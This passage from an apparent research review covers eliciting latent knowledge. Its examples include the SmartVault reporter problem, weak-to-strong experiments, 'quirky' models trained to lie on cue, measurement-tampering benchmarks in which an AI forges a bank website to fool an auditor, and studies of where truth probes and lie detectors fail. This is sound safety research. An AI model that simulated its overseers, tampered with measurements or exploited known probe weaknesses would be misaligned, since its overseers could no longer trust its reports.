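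A penalty on computation time favors the translator only if translating takes less computation than simulating a person. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so the translator can look it up, while the simulator has to go through a person's reasoning for every question. But if the predictor has 10^13 nodes, the translator might have to consult a great many of them to answer even a simple question, while simulating a person takes no more computation than before. Harder questions would slow the simulator down, but they would help only if the translator could answer them. Asking for the contents of an encrypted message, for example, doesn't help if the predictor can't decrypt it either. Christiano and colleagues think that cleverly chosen questions might still give the translator a lasting advantage, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier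 ones.

Developers could also penalise a reporter for relying on anything the predictor computes late, since the predictor computes the finished video last. If a robber hides his theft behind a fake screen that later rips on camera, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator has to wait for the rip. This penalty can fail if the robber first rigs the camera so well that nobody will ever notice anything. The predictor then works out that the camera is rigged before it works out whether he takes the diamond. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is safe can therefore finish before the translator.

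Developers could also change the predictor's inner workings and see whether the reporter still gives plausible answers. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a Chinese translator with a recording in Klingon. If the translation is still fluent, the translator has been making things up. The simulator needs only the video, so it would keep giving plausible answers with many different predictors. But a reporter could defeat this test by storing a description of the original predictor, giving nonsense whenever it finds a different one, and simulating a person otherwise. If the predictor is simple to describe, as a model built from a few laws of physics might be, this description takes very little space to store.

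The penalty on inconsistency compares answers from many situations. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Some of the vault's plans repeatedly access the same place in a computer's memory, which looks harmless but often corrupts the camera. For these plans, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really stops the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who knows nothing about the memory trick would give each of these outcomes a 1% chance, and so would consider them equally likely explanations when the diamond looks safe.

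The simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a safe diamond in about 25%, but almost never both. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a safe diamond in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as independence predicts. Developers could therefore detect the simulator by how rarely it reports both, and penalise it.

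A more elaborate reporter could start with the simulator's answers, compute which patterns would look suspicious, and adjust the answers to remove them. This requires finding where the person's model is wrong. Running the whole predictor many times would take a lot of compute, but a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the predictor is 10^12 times the size of the person's model, a model only twice the size of the person's could reveal the errors with a tiny fraction of the compute, and faking consistency would then take less compute than translating. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from conclusive and think some consistency check may well give the translator a large advantage.

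Several of these counterexamples need a predictor enormously larger than a human's model of the world, and Christiano and colleagues admit that their example from physics isn't very realistic. The counterexamples show that no single penalty is guaranteed to work, but not that a combination of penalties would usually fail. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem can be solved even in the worst case. But developers who rely on a penalty would want to know whether it favours the translator in their own system and by how much, and they cannot learn this from the training answers.

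Developers would also need a bias strong enough to outweigh mistakes in the labels. In the earlier calculation, two predictable mistakes among the 1,000 labels would almost exactly cancel a million-to-one bias for the translator, since 999 × 999 is 998,001. A third would put the simulator ahead by nearly 1,000 to 1. To keep mistakes rare or harmless, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only those answers that people are confident are wrong, training an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, and rechecking the few labels that most influence the result. If training takes a billion labels, developers would need an error rate of about one in a billion, which Christiano and colleagues think may be achievable with enough care.

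### Evidence from inside the system

The translator and the simulator give the same correct answers to easy questions, so no number of those answers can show which one developers have trained. Developers would have further evidence if they could see how the reporter reaches its answers. Suppose a test of the reporter's inner workings is positive for 90% of translators and 10% of simulators. One positive result would multiply the odds that the reporter is a translator by nine.

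The definitions suggest such a test, in which researchers would change the part of the predictor that represents the diamond but leave the predicted video as it was. Only the translator's answer should change. Mini and colleagues did something similar when they swapped the activations that tracked the cheese in their maze network, but they could find those activations only because they could see the cheese. In the vault, researchers could use scenes they understand to find which part of the predictor represents the diamond, but they would have to assume that the same part represents it during a theft that nobody understands. They would also need some reporters already known to be translators or simulators to measure how often the test was right.

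Friedl and colleagues recommend work on feedback from a system's internal states, though they propose no method of their own. If developers train a reporter on such feedback, it might learn to pass the internal test in a way they did not foresee, just as it might learn to look consistent.

### Flawed feedback that works anyway

Many people who train AI systems will find these arguments too pessimistic. Training data are always incomplete and usually contain errors, yet trained models often do what their developers intended. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible reason. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. If a model already has a good grasp of what its developers want, doing that may be simpler to learn than doing it with all their mistakes added. The paper cites an experiment by Burns and colleagues in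 which strong models, trained on the answers of weaker ones, corrected some of the errors in those answers.

A model can correct its teacher without contradicting Theorem 5.1, which guarantees dishonesty only for agents that get the best possible score from the evaluator. Such a model gives up some of that score, and real training may stop well short of the maximum.

But Harris and colleagues expect this kind of correction to fail when the errors are systematic. Their main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Agreement is a simple rule, and it earns a lot of reward if evaluators like it. They tested a remedy on one-digit addition. A model saw a problem and a user's answer, and had to judge whether the answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing with the user, with s varying between 0.5 and 1.5.

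If s is spread evenly over this range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as correcting it. When the user is right, an honest model and one that always agrees give the same reply. So both earn the same on average, and training with this basic form of the reward does not favor honesty. This fits the results well, since the model was right 52.6% of the time before training and 51.5% afterwards.

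To remedy this, Harris and colleagues stated in each prompt how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they told the model that its evaluator had a suggestibility of 0%, which was outside the range it had trained on. Its accuracy rose to 73.8% on average, while a model trained with the same descriptions in random order reached only 48.4%. The method worked in six of the nine training runs, but the model stayed sycophantic in the other three.

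Harris and colleagues also trained a model on articles written from four partisan viewpoints, then asked it for unbiased ones. The model was even-handed 64.8% of the time when each training prompt named the viewpoint, compared with 49.8% when the prompts did not. Before this training, it had scored 82.0%, although it had also refused more requests. Naming the viewpoints therefore prevented only part of the decline caused by the partisan articles. The researchers treat the figures as a rough indication because the AI judge that did the scoring was from the same family as the model that wrote the articles.

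These tests are small, but they support a limited version of the optimistic reply, that a model can sometimes behave better than its feedback if its developers tell it what is wrong with the feedback. The descriptions of the flaws had to be accurate, since random ones did not help. Developers who don't know what they are overlooking cannot describe it accurately, though they could still ask the model to imagine an evaluator who overlooks nothing.

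The wider evidence that models generalise well comes from cases that somebody could eventually check. It is a reason to expect honesty to extend some way beyond the training questions, but it is weaker for questions that nobody can ever check.

### When the variables are not shared

The theorems assume that people and the AI share variables. That assumption holds in the diamond example, where the two reporters give different answers to a question everybody understands, and one reporter is right.

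If an AI has developed a concept that people lack, the contrast between the two reporters no longer holds. The direct translator fills in the nodes of the person's net, which has no node for that concept, and the human simulator has no opinion to simulate. People can also ask about something that corresponds to nothing in the AI's model, and Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be in that case. Their encouraging result no longer applies, and neither do the discouraging ones, since Theorem 4.1 equates honest and true answers only for variables that appear in both the world's diagram and the agent's.

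## Experiments on honesty carried from easy questions to hard ones

Researchers can't score a model on questions that nobody can answer, but they can simulate the problem using questions whose answers they know. They withhold some of the answers during training, then use them to score the trained model.

### Strong models with weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned the large model on those labels, including the wrong ones. To find out how well the large model could do, they also trained a copy of it on the correct answers. They did not sort most of the questions by difficulty, so the hard ones were, in effect, those the small model got wrong.

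They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the test questions right, and the large model gets 90% when trained on correct answers but 75% when trained on the small model's answers. The large model has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so it has recovered half the gap. If it had copied the small model exactly, it would have scored 60% and recovered none of the gap.

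The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. On 22 sets of language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of the much older GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller, but close to nothing with the smallest supervisors. Students did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, usually recovering about 10%. This result matters in practice because developers use such predictions to reward assistants in training.

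On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues raised some of these figures considerably by adding a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. None of their methods worked in every setting.

A student that learns its supervisor's mistakes is behaving like a human simulator. Burns and colleagues found some imitation of this kind, since students often agreed with their supervisors at a higher rate than the supervisors were right. But larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging, but the mistakes of a small language model may be unusually hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues expect future models to have a detailed understanding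 of human behaviour, which would make human mistakes easier to copy. They also note that GPT-4 was trained on text written by people, which already contained human-level answers. But nobody has written down the superhuman knowledge that developers would want to draw out of a later system.

On the language tasks, students often did best partway through training and then began to absorb their supervisors' errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the student's error and reaches a similar conclusion, that the main limits come from the quality of the weak model and from training the student too hard on the weak model's labels.

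### Correct labels for easy questions only

A developer might prefer to collect labels only where people are sure of them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, sorting questions mostly by human standards of difficulty. In school science, questions from grades 3 to 5 counted as easy and those from grade 8 as hard. In more advanced science and mathematics, high-school questions counted as easy and college questions as hard. Arithmetic word problems counted as easy if they took two or three steps and hard if they took six to eleven.

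Hase and colleagues compared a model's scores on hard questions with no training, after training on easy questions, and after training on hard ones. If these scores were 50%, 58% and 60%, easy training would provide 8 of the 10 points gained from hard training, or 80%. In their experiments the figure was usually between 70% and 100%, though a high percentage can describe a small gain, as it does in this example. They suggest that the easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, in a way that does not depend on how hard the question is. A solution to ELK would need to do this.

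They also saw signs of a decline when the training and test questions were far enough apart in difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, looked at this more closely and got much less favourable results. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had answered them, using a formula from educational testing with the same sigmoid as the maze probe:

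probability of a correct answer = sigmoid(θ − β),

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. They divided each dataset into ten equal groups, trained a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. On a set of exam questions, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on other easy questions but deteriorated quickly on the harder half. Sometimes training left a model worse than it had been without any.

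*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) likewise found that models trained on easier problems did not generalise to harder ones. Its models trained on the hardest problems could also solve the simple ones, whereas Kordi and colleagues often found that training on hard problems did not help with easy ones.

Part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues comes from what counts as hard. Kordi and colleagues found that in most datasets, human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little or no correlation with difficulty for the models. A question that is hard for people but easy for the model is a good stand-in for a hidden fact, because the model has an answer that people lack. When a question is hard for the model, a wrong answer may only mean that the model lacks the right one. The poor results on the hardest groups are therefore weaker evidence about honesty than about ability. But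 Hase and colleagues also got good results with one measure based on models, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement. Hase and colleagues also used broader easy and hard groups, often the bottom and top 30% of a dataset, and some of their methods left the model itself unchanged.

### Models that answer falsely on cue

The models in the experiments so far could be wrong, but they had not been trained to say one thing while knowing another. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to do this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". With Bob, for example, a model would approve an addition if the first digit of the sum was one too high. In another task, it would decide whether a city was in the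 northern hemisphere by checking whether it was east of Greenwich. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models.

They measured difficulty in each task by a quantity such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or the population of a city. They called the easiest quarter of the questions easy and the hardest quarter hard. In the main test, they fitted probes on Alice's easy questions and used them to read the activations on Bob's hard ones. The probes had not been fitted on any questions that difficult, or on any context in which the model answered falsely.

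The best probe had an AUC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained to follow Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts. It therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between the other two, and 89% when the questions were not restricted by difficulty. The models evidently still represented the right answer in a form that a simple probe could find, even while giving Bob's wrong one.

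The results were uneven, and on a set of science questions the best method recovered only 40% of the gap. In the last layers, probes sometimes tracked what the model was about to answer instead of what was true. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which the probe did nearly as well as at its best layer. This rule requires only Alice's answers to easy questions, but they adopted it partly because they had seen middle layers transfer better.

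They also fitted a detector to the normal pattern of probe readings on Alice's easy questions, using no examples of Bob's behaviour. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of about 0.95. A detector like this would warn people not to rely on an answer, but it would not give them the correct one.

The Alice and Bob models differ from the SmartVault's reporter in a way that favours the probes. The fine-tuning that taught a model Bob's errors also taught it Alice's correct answers, including those to hard questions, and the model had two ways of answering, one of which was always right. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge a worse possibility, in which a model always uses a single mechanism that does not track the truth but gives false answers only where people cannot check. A probe fitted on easy questions might then read that mechanism accurately and still be wrong about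 the hard ones.

### A diamond made of code

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault and its diamond into short computer programs. Each program begins with a list that contains a diamond object. Lines of code for a protector and a robber then change the list, and three printed measurements indicate whether the vault still holds something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and something described as "Diamond". In one case, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness, and other lines rewrite the vault's functions so that the shine and description still come out right, which makes all three measurements positive even though the diamond is gone.

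The easy programs use 29 types of action that never fool all the measurements. The hard ones also use another 76 types, some of which can fool them all. For training, the researchers supplied 5,000 easy programs with trustworthy measurements and 20,000 hard ones. In a tenth of the hard programs, every measurement was positive even though the diamond was gone, and the researchers did not reveal which programs these were. A classifier that looks for the diamond and one that predicts positive measurements do equally well on all the easy programs, just as the direct translator and the human simulator do in the vault.

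Roger and colleagues scored each method by its AUC for separating programs with a real diamond from those with only false signs of one. They built three other datasets with a similar design. One contains stories in which an AI has to make a certain profit and sometimes forges a bank's website to fool the auditor. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but did not reach the best possible performance. Training a model to recognise the missing diamond was easy with the true labels, so the difficulty was in learning to do this from the easy programs and the unreliable measurements.

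### Probes in unfamiliar territory

Many later studies vary the subject or the type of falsehood instead of the difficulty. These differences also matter for hidden facts, because the questions people can't check may differ from the training questions in more than difficulty.

A probe can transfer perfectly to new subjects by detecting something other than lying. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to recognise a small model's lies about one of three subjects (geography, science and history), and the probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the other two. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt.

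*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) controls for this problem by training a second classifier on the wording alone. This classifier did little better than chance on most of the datasets that Marks and Tegmark used in 2023 to find a "truth direction" in models' activations, so wording does not explain most of their results. When trained on statements that one number is larger than another, the wording-only classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The published probe also did poorly on these statements, classifying only 7% correctly in a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% in one with 70 billion.

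A probe that is almost perfectly accurate on its own task can have its classifications reversed by a small change in wording. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements, and they were nearly perfect from the fourth layer of the network onward. On negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 classified true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers handled both versions well. Accuracy on the original statements could not have shown which layer's probe to trust.

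The evidence is mixed on whether models have a single representation of truth for every subject. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes trained on different tasks in three modest-sized models. Most pairs of probes pointed in quite different directions, and a probe worked on another task only when its direction was similar to that of the other task's probe. Probes for different sets of factual questions, however, worked on one another's tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found good transfer among five types of truth in the larger Llama 3.3 70B. But probes trained on sycophantic lies did not transfer to those five, and probes trained on another kind of lie had an AUC of about 0.28, well below chance. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. The representation of sycophantic lies was closer to the others before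 the model was trained as a chat assistant, so a developer can't assume that a probe will still transfer after further training.

Results on deception are similar. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes built for particular types of deception ranked among the three best for their own type in only 8 of 16 cases. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes tests of several probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself could detect lies in the part that uses questions about hazardous knowledge, and nobody could train such a probe for lies they couldn't recognise. Some failures may also come from faulty labels, since Cooney and colleagues found that models trained to lie do not always believe the opposite of what they say.

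In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions that make such methods fail. They tested methods that use no labels, along with a probe trained only on easy statements comparing the size of numbers. They report that *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes can carry over from simple statements to harder multiple-choice questions. They suspected that earlier tests were too favourable, because truth was usually the most prominent difference among the examples.

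They therefore used political statements, which vary in political leaning as well as correctness. When they used the easy-to-hard probe to judge which statements were factually correct, its answers matched political leaning better than correctness. In another test, they mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions that are neither objectively right nor wrong. The probe should have been much more confident about the mathematics, but it was similarly confident about both.

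It did better at identifying malicious computer commands, with an AUC of 0.87 using the activations of a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 using those of a model with 8 billion. None of the methods was reliable on all the challenges. Canavan and colleagues warn that without correct answers, such a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

Honesty training and truth probes often work somewhat beyond the cases they were trained on. They work best when the new cases resemble the old ones or when the training was varied, but researchers cannot yet reliably predict where they will fail. Most of the recent studies used openly available models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, which are well behind the strongest current systems. Larger models often did better in these comparisons, but in the chess experiments, larger student models recovered less of the performance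 gap.

### What the tests show about hidden facts

These experiments give grounds for hope about hidden facts. They show that a model can hold an answer that its teacher lacks, or that contradicts its own output, and that people can sometimes get at this answer with training on easier cases. Strong students did not copy every mistake their teachers made, and Bob's prompts did not erase the right answer from the activations, although it would have been reasonable to expect either result beforehand.

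Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe no more accurate than the experts can still help if it makes different mistakes. If an expert and a probe each misjudge one vault in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about one vault in a hundred. The owner could investigate whenever the two disagree. But people would need some vaults with known contents to check whether the mistakes are independent.

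In every one of these tests, the researchers scored the results against known answers. GPT-2 could not work out the answers that GPT-4 should have given, but the researchers could look them up. The questions were also about things people already understand, such as sums, cities, chess moves and diamonds. The tests are therefore evidence about facts hidden from a particular overseer, and applying their results to facts hidden from everyone is an extrapolation.

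### Extending a trend beyond the scored questions

Developers might try to extrapolate from a trend. Suppose they sort questions into ten levels by how much expert work it takes to check an answer, and they can check the first eight. If a reporter answers correctly 97% of the time at each of those eight levels, developers would naturally expect about the same at the ninth.

The steady score is good evidence that the reporter does not gradually get worse as questions get harder, since a reporter that did would probably have begun to score lower by level eight. But it is not evidence against a human simulator. A human simulator's score would fall only once questions were hard enough for people to get wrong, and at that point the developers no longer have known answers to score it against.

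Developers could get better evidence by taking training labels from people who can manage only the first four levels and having experts score the answers at levels five to eight. A reporter that simulated the labellers would begin to fail at level five. The developers could repeat this with increasingly capable labellers, such as schoolchildren, university students and professional scientists. Burns and colleagues propose something similar for future studies, with labels from third-graders. If the reporter's accuracy did not drop past each group's limit, that would be some evidence that it would also hold up past the limit of the best experts. The results with small language models as teachers are a first step, but the students recovered only part of the gap, so the errors a simulator would make had not disappeared even there.

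The trend could still fail at the last boundary for several reasons. A strong model may find the best experts' mistakes easier to predict than a weaker model finds a third-grader's. The hardest questions may also differ from the rest in some other way, and features as ordinary as a "not" or a political slant have made probes inaccurate. In the vault, the search procedure picked some of the plans that nobody can check because they fool people, so the uncheckable plans differ from the others in more than difficulty. The AI itself may also not know the answers, and Canavan and colleagues' results suggest that a probe's confidence might not drop when that happens. Their results also do not test what happens if an AI deliberately interferes with the method.

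Extrapolation also requires a difficulty scale that continues past the last scored question. For hidden facts, the scale roughly does continue. A diamond theft that nobody can detect is harder to check than one an expert can detect, but an answer about either is right or wrong in the same sense. A question that depends on an alien concept cannot be placed above level ten in this way, because people cannot state the question and so cannot measure its difficulty.

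## Methods that need no known answers

Developers who have no answers they trust, even to easy questions, could look inside a model for something that behaves as knowledge should. For example, if a model represents whether statements are true, it should represent a statement and its negation as having opposite truth values. Developers can check for that pattern without knowing which of the two is true. The ELK report's penalty on inconsistency relies on a similar idea, but only to supplement training with labels.

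### A statement and its negation

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this idea to train a probe, with a method they named contrast-consistent search (CCS). They wrote out each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then ran both texts through a language model and recorded the activations. The different endings make the activations differ whatever the question. To remove most of this difference, they subtracted the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. Any difference between true and false statements should remain.

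They then fit a probe with the same sigmoid formula as the one for the maze. It gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and a probability p⁻ that the "No" text is true. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average, over all the questions, of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + (min{p⁺, p⁻})².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. The loss can be computed without knowing the correct answers, and is 0.25 for the pair 0.5 and 0.5, 0.05 for 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01.

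The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gives 0.01 to the statement that cats are mammals and 0.99 to its denial has the same loss as one that swaps the two values. In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways against the correct answers and reported the better score, though they also describe a way to choose the direction without labels.

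Averaged over ten sets of questions and five models, the CCS probes were right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment to balance their answers, gave 67.2%, and probes fitted with correct labels gave 83.7%. A CCS probe fitted on one set of questions usually worked about as well on the others. In another test, the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4% correct to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Apparently the model still represented correct answers internally when it no longer gave them. Burns and colleagues caution that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual prompt may have confused this model without leading it to imitate the errors.

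The method can work only if a model can tell whether a text is true and does so while processing it. Burns and colleagues write that it is unclear when these conditions hold.

### Other features that pass the same check

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy their formula. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. A set of 1,000 questions has 2^1000 possible sets of answers, and each of them has a probe with zero loss.

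A real probe can compute only a weighted sum of activations, so it cannot produce most of these sets of answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not show which probe the training will find. They argue that training will find the most prominent feature in the activations, and their experiments tested whether that feature is truth.

Researchers ran film reviews through a model with 70 billion parameters and used CCS and two other methods that need no labels to classify the reviews as positive or negative. All three methods did well with ordinary prompts. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes now separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts without error.

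Real datasets rarely contain anything so odd, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, randomly set to positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the methods may not have been tracking an opinion, since a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

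A further experiment removed that possibility by never giving Alice's view of the text in question. The prompt showed her sorting other texts by topic, always correctly except for texts about companies, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give for texts about companies and the right answer for other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. The other two methods mostly gave the right answers here.

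The consistency formula may also have contributed little to the original results. Burns and colleagues tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique that finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. PCA ignores consistency, yet it reached 70.1% accuracy, close to the 71.2% of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than their separate accuracies would explain. The results may therefore depend largely on the pairs, which people wrote so that the two texts would differ in little except their truth.

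Supporters of CCS have two possible replies. The first is to remove distracting features before searching. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar pairs and normalises each group separately, which should remove both the difference between "Banana" and "Shed" and the one between "Yes" and "No". When Canavan and colleagues tried this, it did not meaningfully change their conclusions. The second reply, which Burns made in a separate essay, is that only a few features will behave like truth, so people can list them and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect the list to be long. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs, which include a human evaluator's, will be roughly consistent.

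### Labels that fit together

Consistency between two answers is a weak requirement, but consistency across thousands might be much stronger. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximisation (ICM), a method that looks for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from all the others.

One example has four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. If someone has marked the statement favouring honesty as true, a model will predict that the same person will mark the statement favouring correct code as true. Each label helps predict the other because both follow from one idea of harmlessness. Marking honesty as harmless and correct code as harmful would make each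 label harder to predict from the other.

ICM gives a set of labels the score

U = α × (sum over all examples of log P(label | example, all the other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions).

P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to a label when its prompt contains the other labeled examples, and α sets the weight of this term. The second term covers simple contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without it, the search can drift toward giving every example the same label, because identical labels are perfectly predictable. This almost always happened when the task was to compare two replies from an assistant.

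Even a few hundred examples can be labelled in too many ways to try them all, so Wen and colleagues start with about eight random labels and add or change one at a time. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label the model considers most likely, repairs any contradictions and recalculates U. The change stays if U rises. If U falls by d, the change stays with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. The algorithm would keep a change that lowered U by 5 points 61% of the time at the start, and 8% of the time once T had fallen to 2. This lets the search escape from a poor set of labels early on. Even when the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

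Models fine-tuned on ICM's labels judged solutions to mathematics problems correctly 77.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for models fine-tuned on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%, while CCS scored 63.0%. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, models fine-tuned on ICM's labels scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models fine-tuned on human annotators' labels. The results were good enough to make Wen and colleagues suspicious, and one of them repeated the work with separate code to make sure that no correct labels had leaked in.

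The closest test to a hidden fact was to tell which of two blog posts was by a man and which was by a woman. Five people were right about 60% of the time. With ICM's labels, the model was right about 80% of the time, almost the same as with the genders the bloggers had reported. ICM could therefore have given people who could not do the task much better answers than their own. Wen and colleagues also used ICM in place of human labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. In another Anthropic model's evaluation, it was as good on average as an assistant trained with human labels, but worse at mathematics and coding.

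They also found a task on which ICM does no better than guessing. They made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and nothing in its idea of a good poem favours the sun. No method could have passed this test, but it shows that ICM can only recover a concept that the model already connects with the words researchers use to describe the task.

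ICM's mistakes also seem to reflect the model's own ideas. Sets of labels that were equally accurate but had randomly placed errors always gave worse results than ICM's. This makes ICM useful for finding out what the model takes to be true. But if the model has a false belief, ICM's errors will be as consistent with one another as its correct labels are, so checking for inconsistencies won't reveal them.

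*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work so well. It treats ICM and several related methods as ways of making a model's answers in different contexts more probable as a set. This amounts to preferring the answers that have the shortest description in terms of what the model learned in pretraining. The search uses no labels, but the whole process, including pretraining, is semi-supervised because ICM benefits from the millions of times people have already used words such as "true" and "harmless" in the training text.

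### Stress tests of 2026

Under less favourable conditions, Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, PCA and a method similar to ICM that uses less compute. In this last method, a model labels a set of examples repeatedly, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. An earlier study had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's.

The researchers gave a model correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and added a sentence in which a character agreed with one solution chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points and changing the grammatical tense by less than 2, probably because the model represents these features less prominently than someone's agreement. With political statements, CCS and the ICM-like method tracked political leaning more than correctness, as the easy-to-hard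 probe had. Only some combinations of many PCA probes avoided this error.

Methods without labels also struggled because most commands that an AI runs on a computer are harmless. When at least 99% of the examples were harmless, none of these methods exceeded an AUC of 0.75 at ranking harmless commands above malicious ones. A lopsided training set did not always hurt, however. On the mathematics problems, CCS did as well or better when every solution in the training set was wrong, but much worse when every solution was right. The researchers had expected it to do worse in both cases.

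Combining several probes or adding some labelled easy questions sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM with its full search and fine-tuning, and some of their data mixtures were artificial, so ICM itself might do better. Their evaluation also favoured the unsupervised probes, because they used the correct answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

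### Putting an activation into words and back

CCS and ICM both start with a question that people have written. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that produces a description of an activation without anyone choosing a question.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and produces a new activation, AR(z). Training minimises the average of

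‖h − AR(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns to get closer to h from the text, and the verbaliser earns more reward for text that makes a closer rebuild possible. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect rebuild. Their NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the remaining squared error was 20% to 40% of what guessing the average would give.

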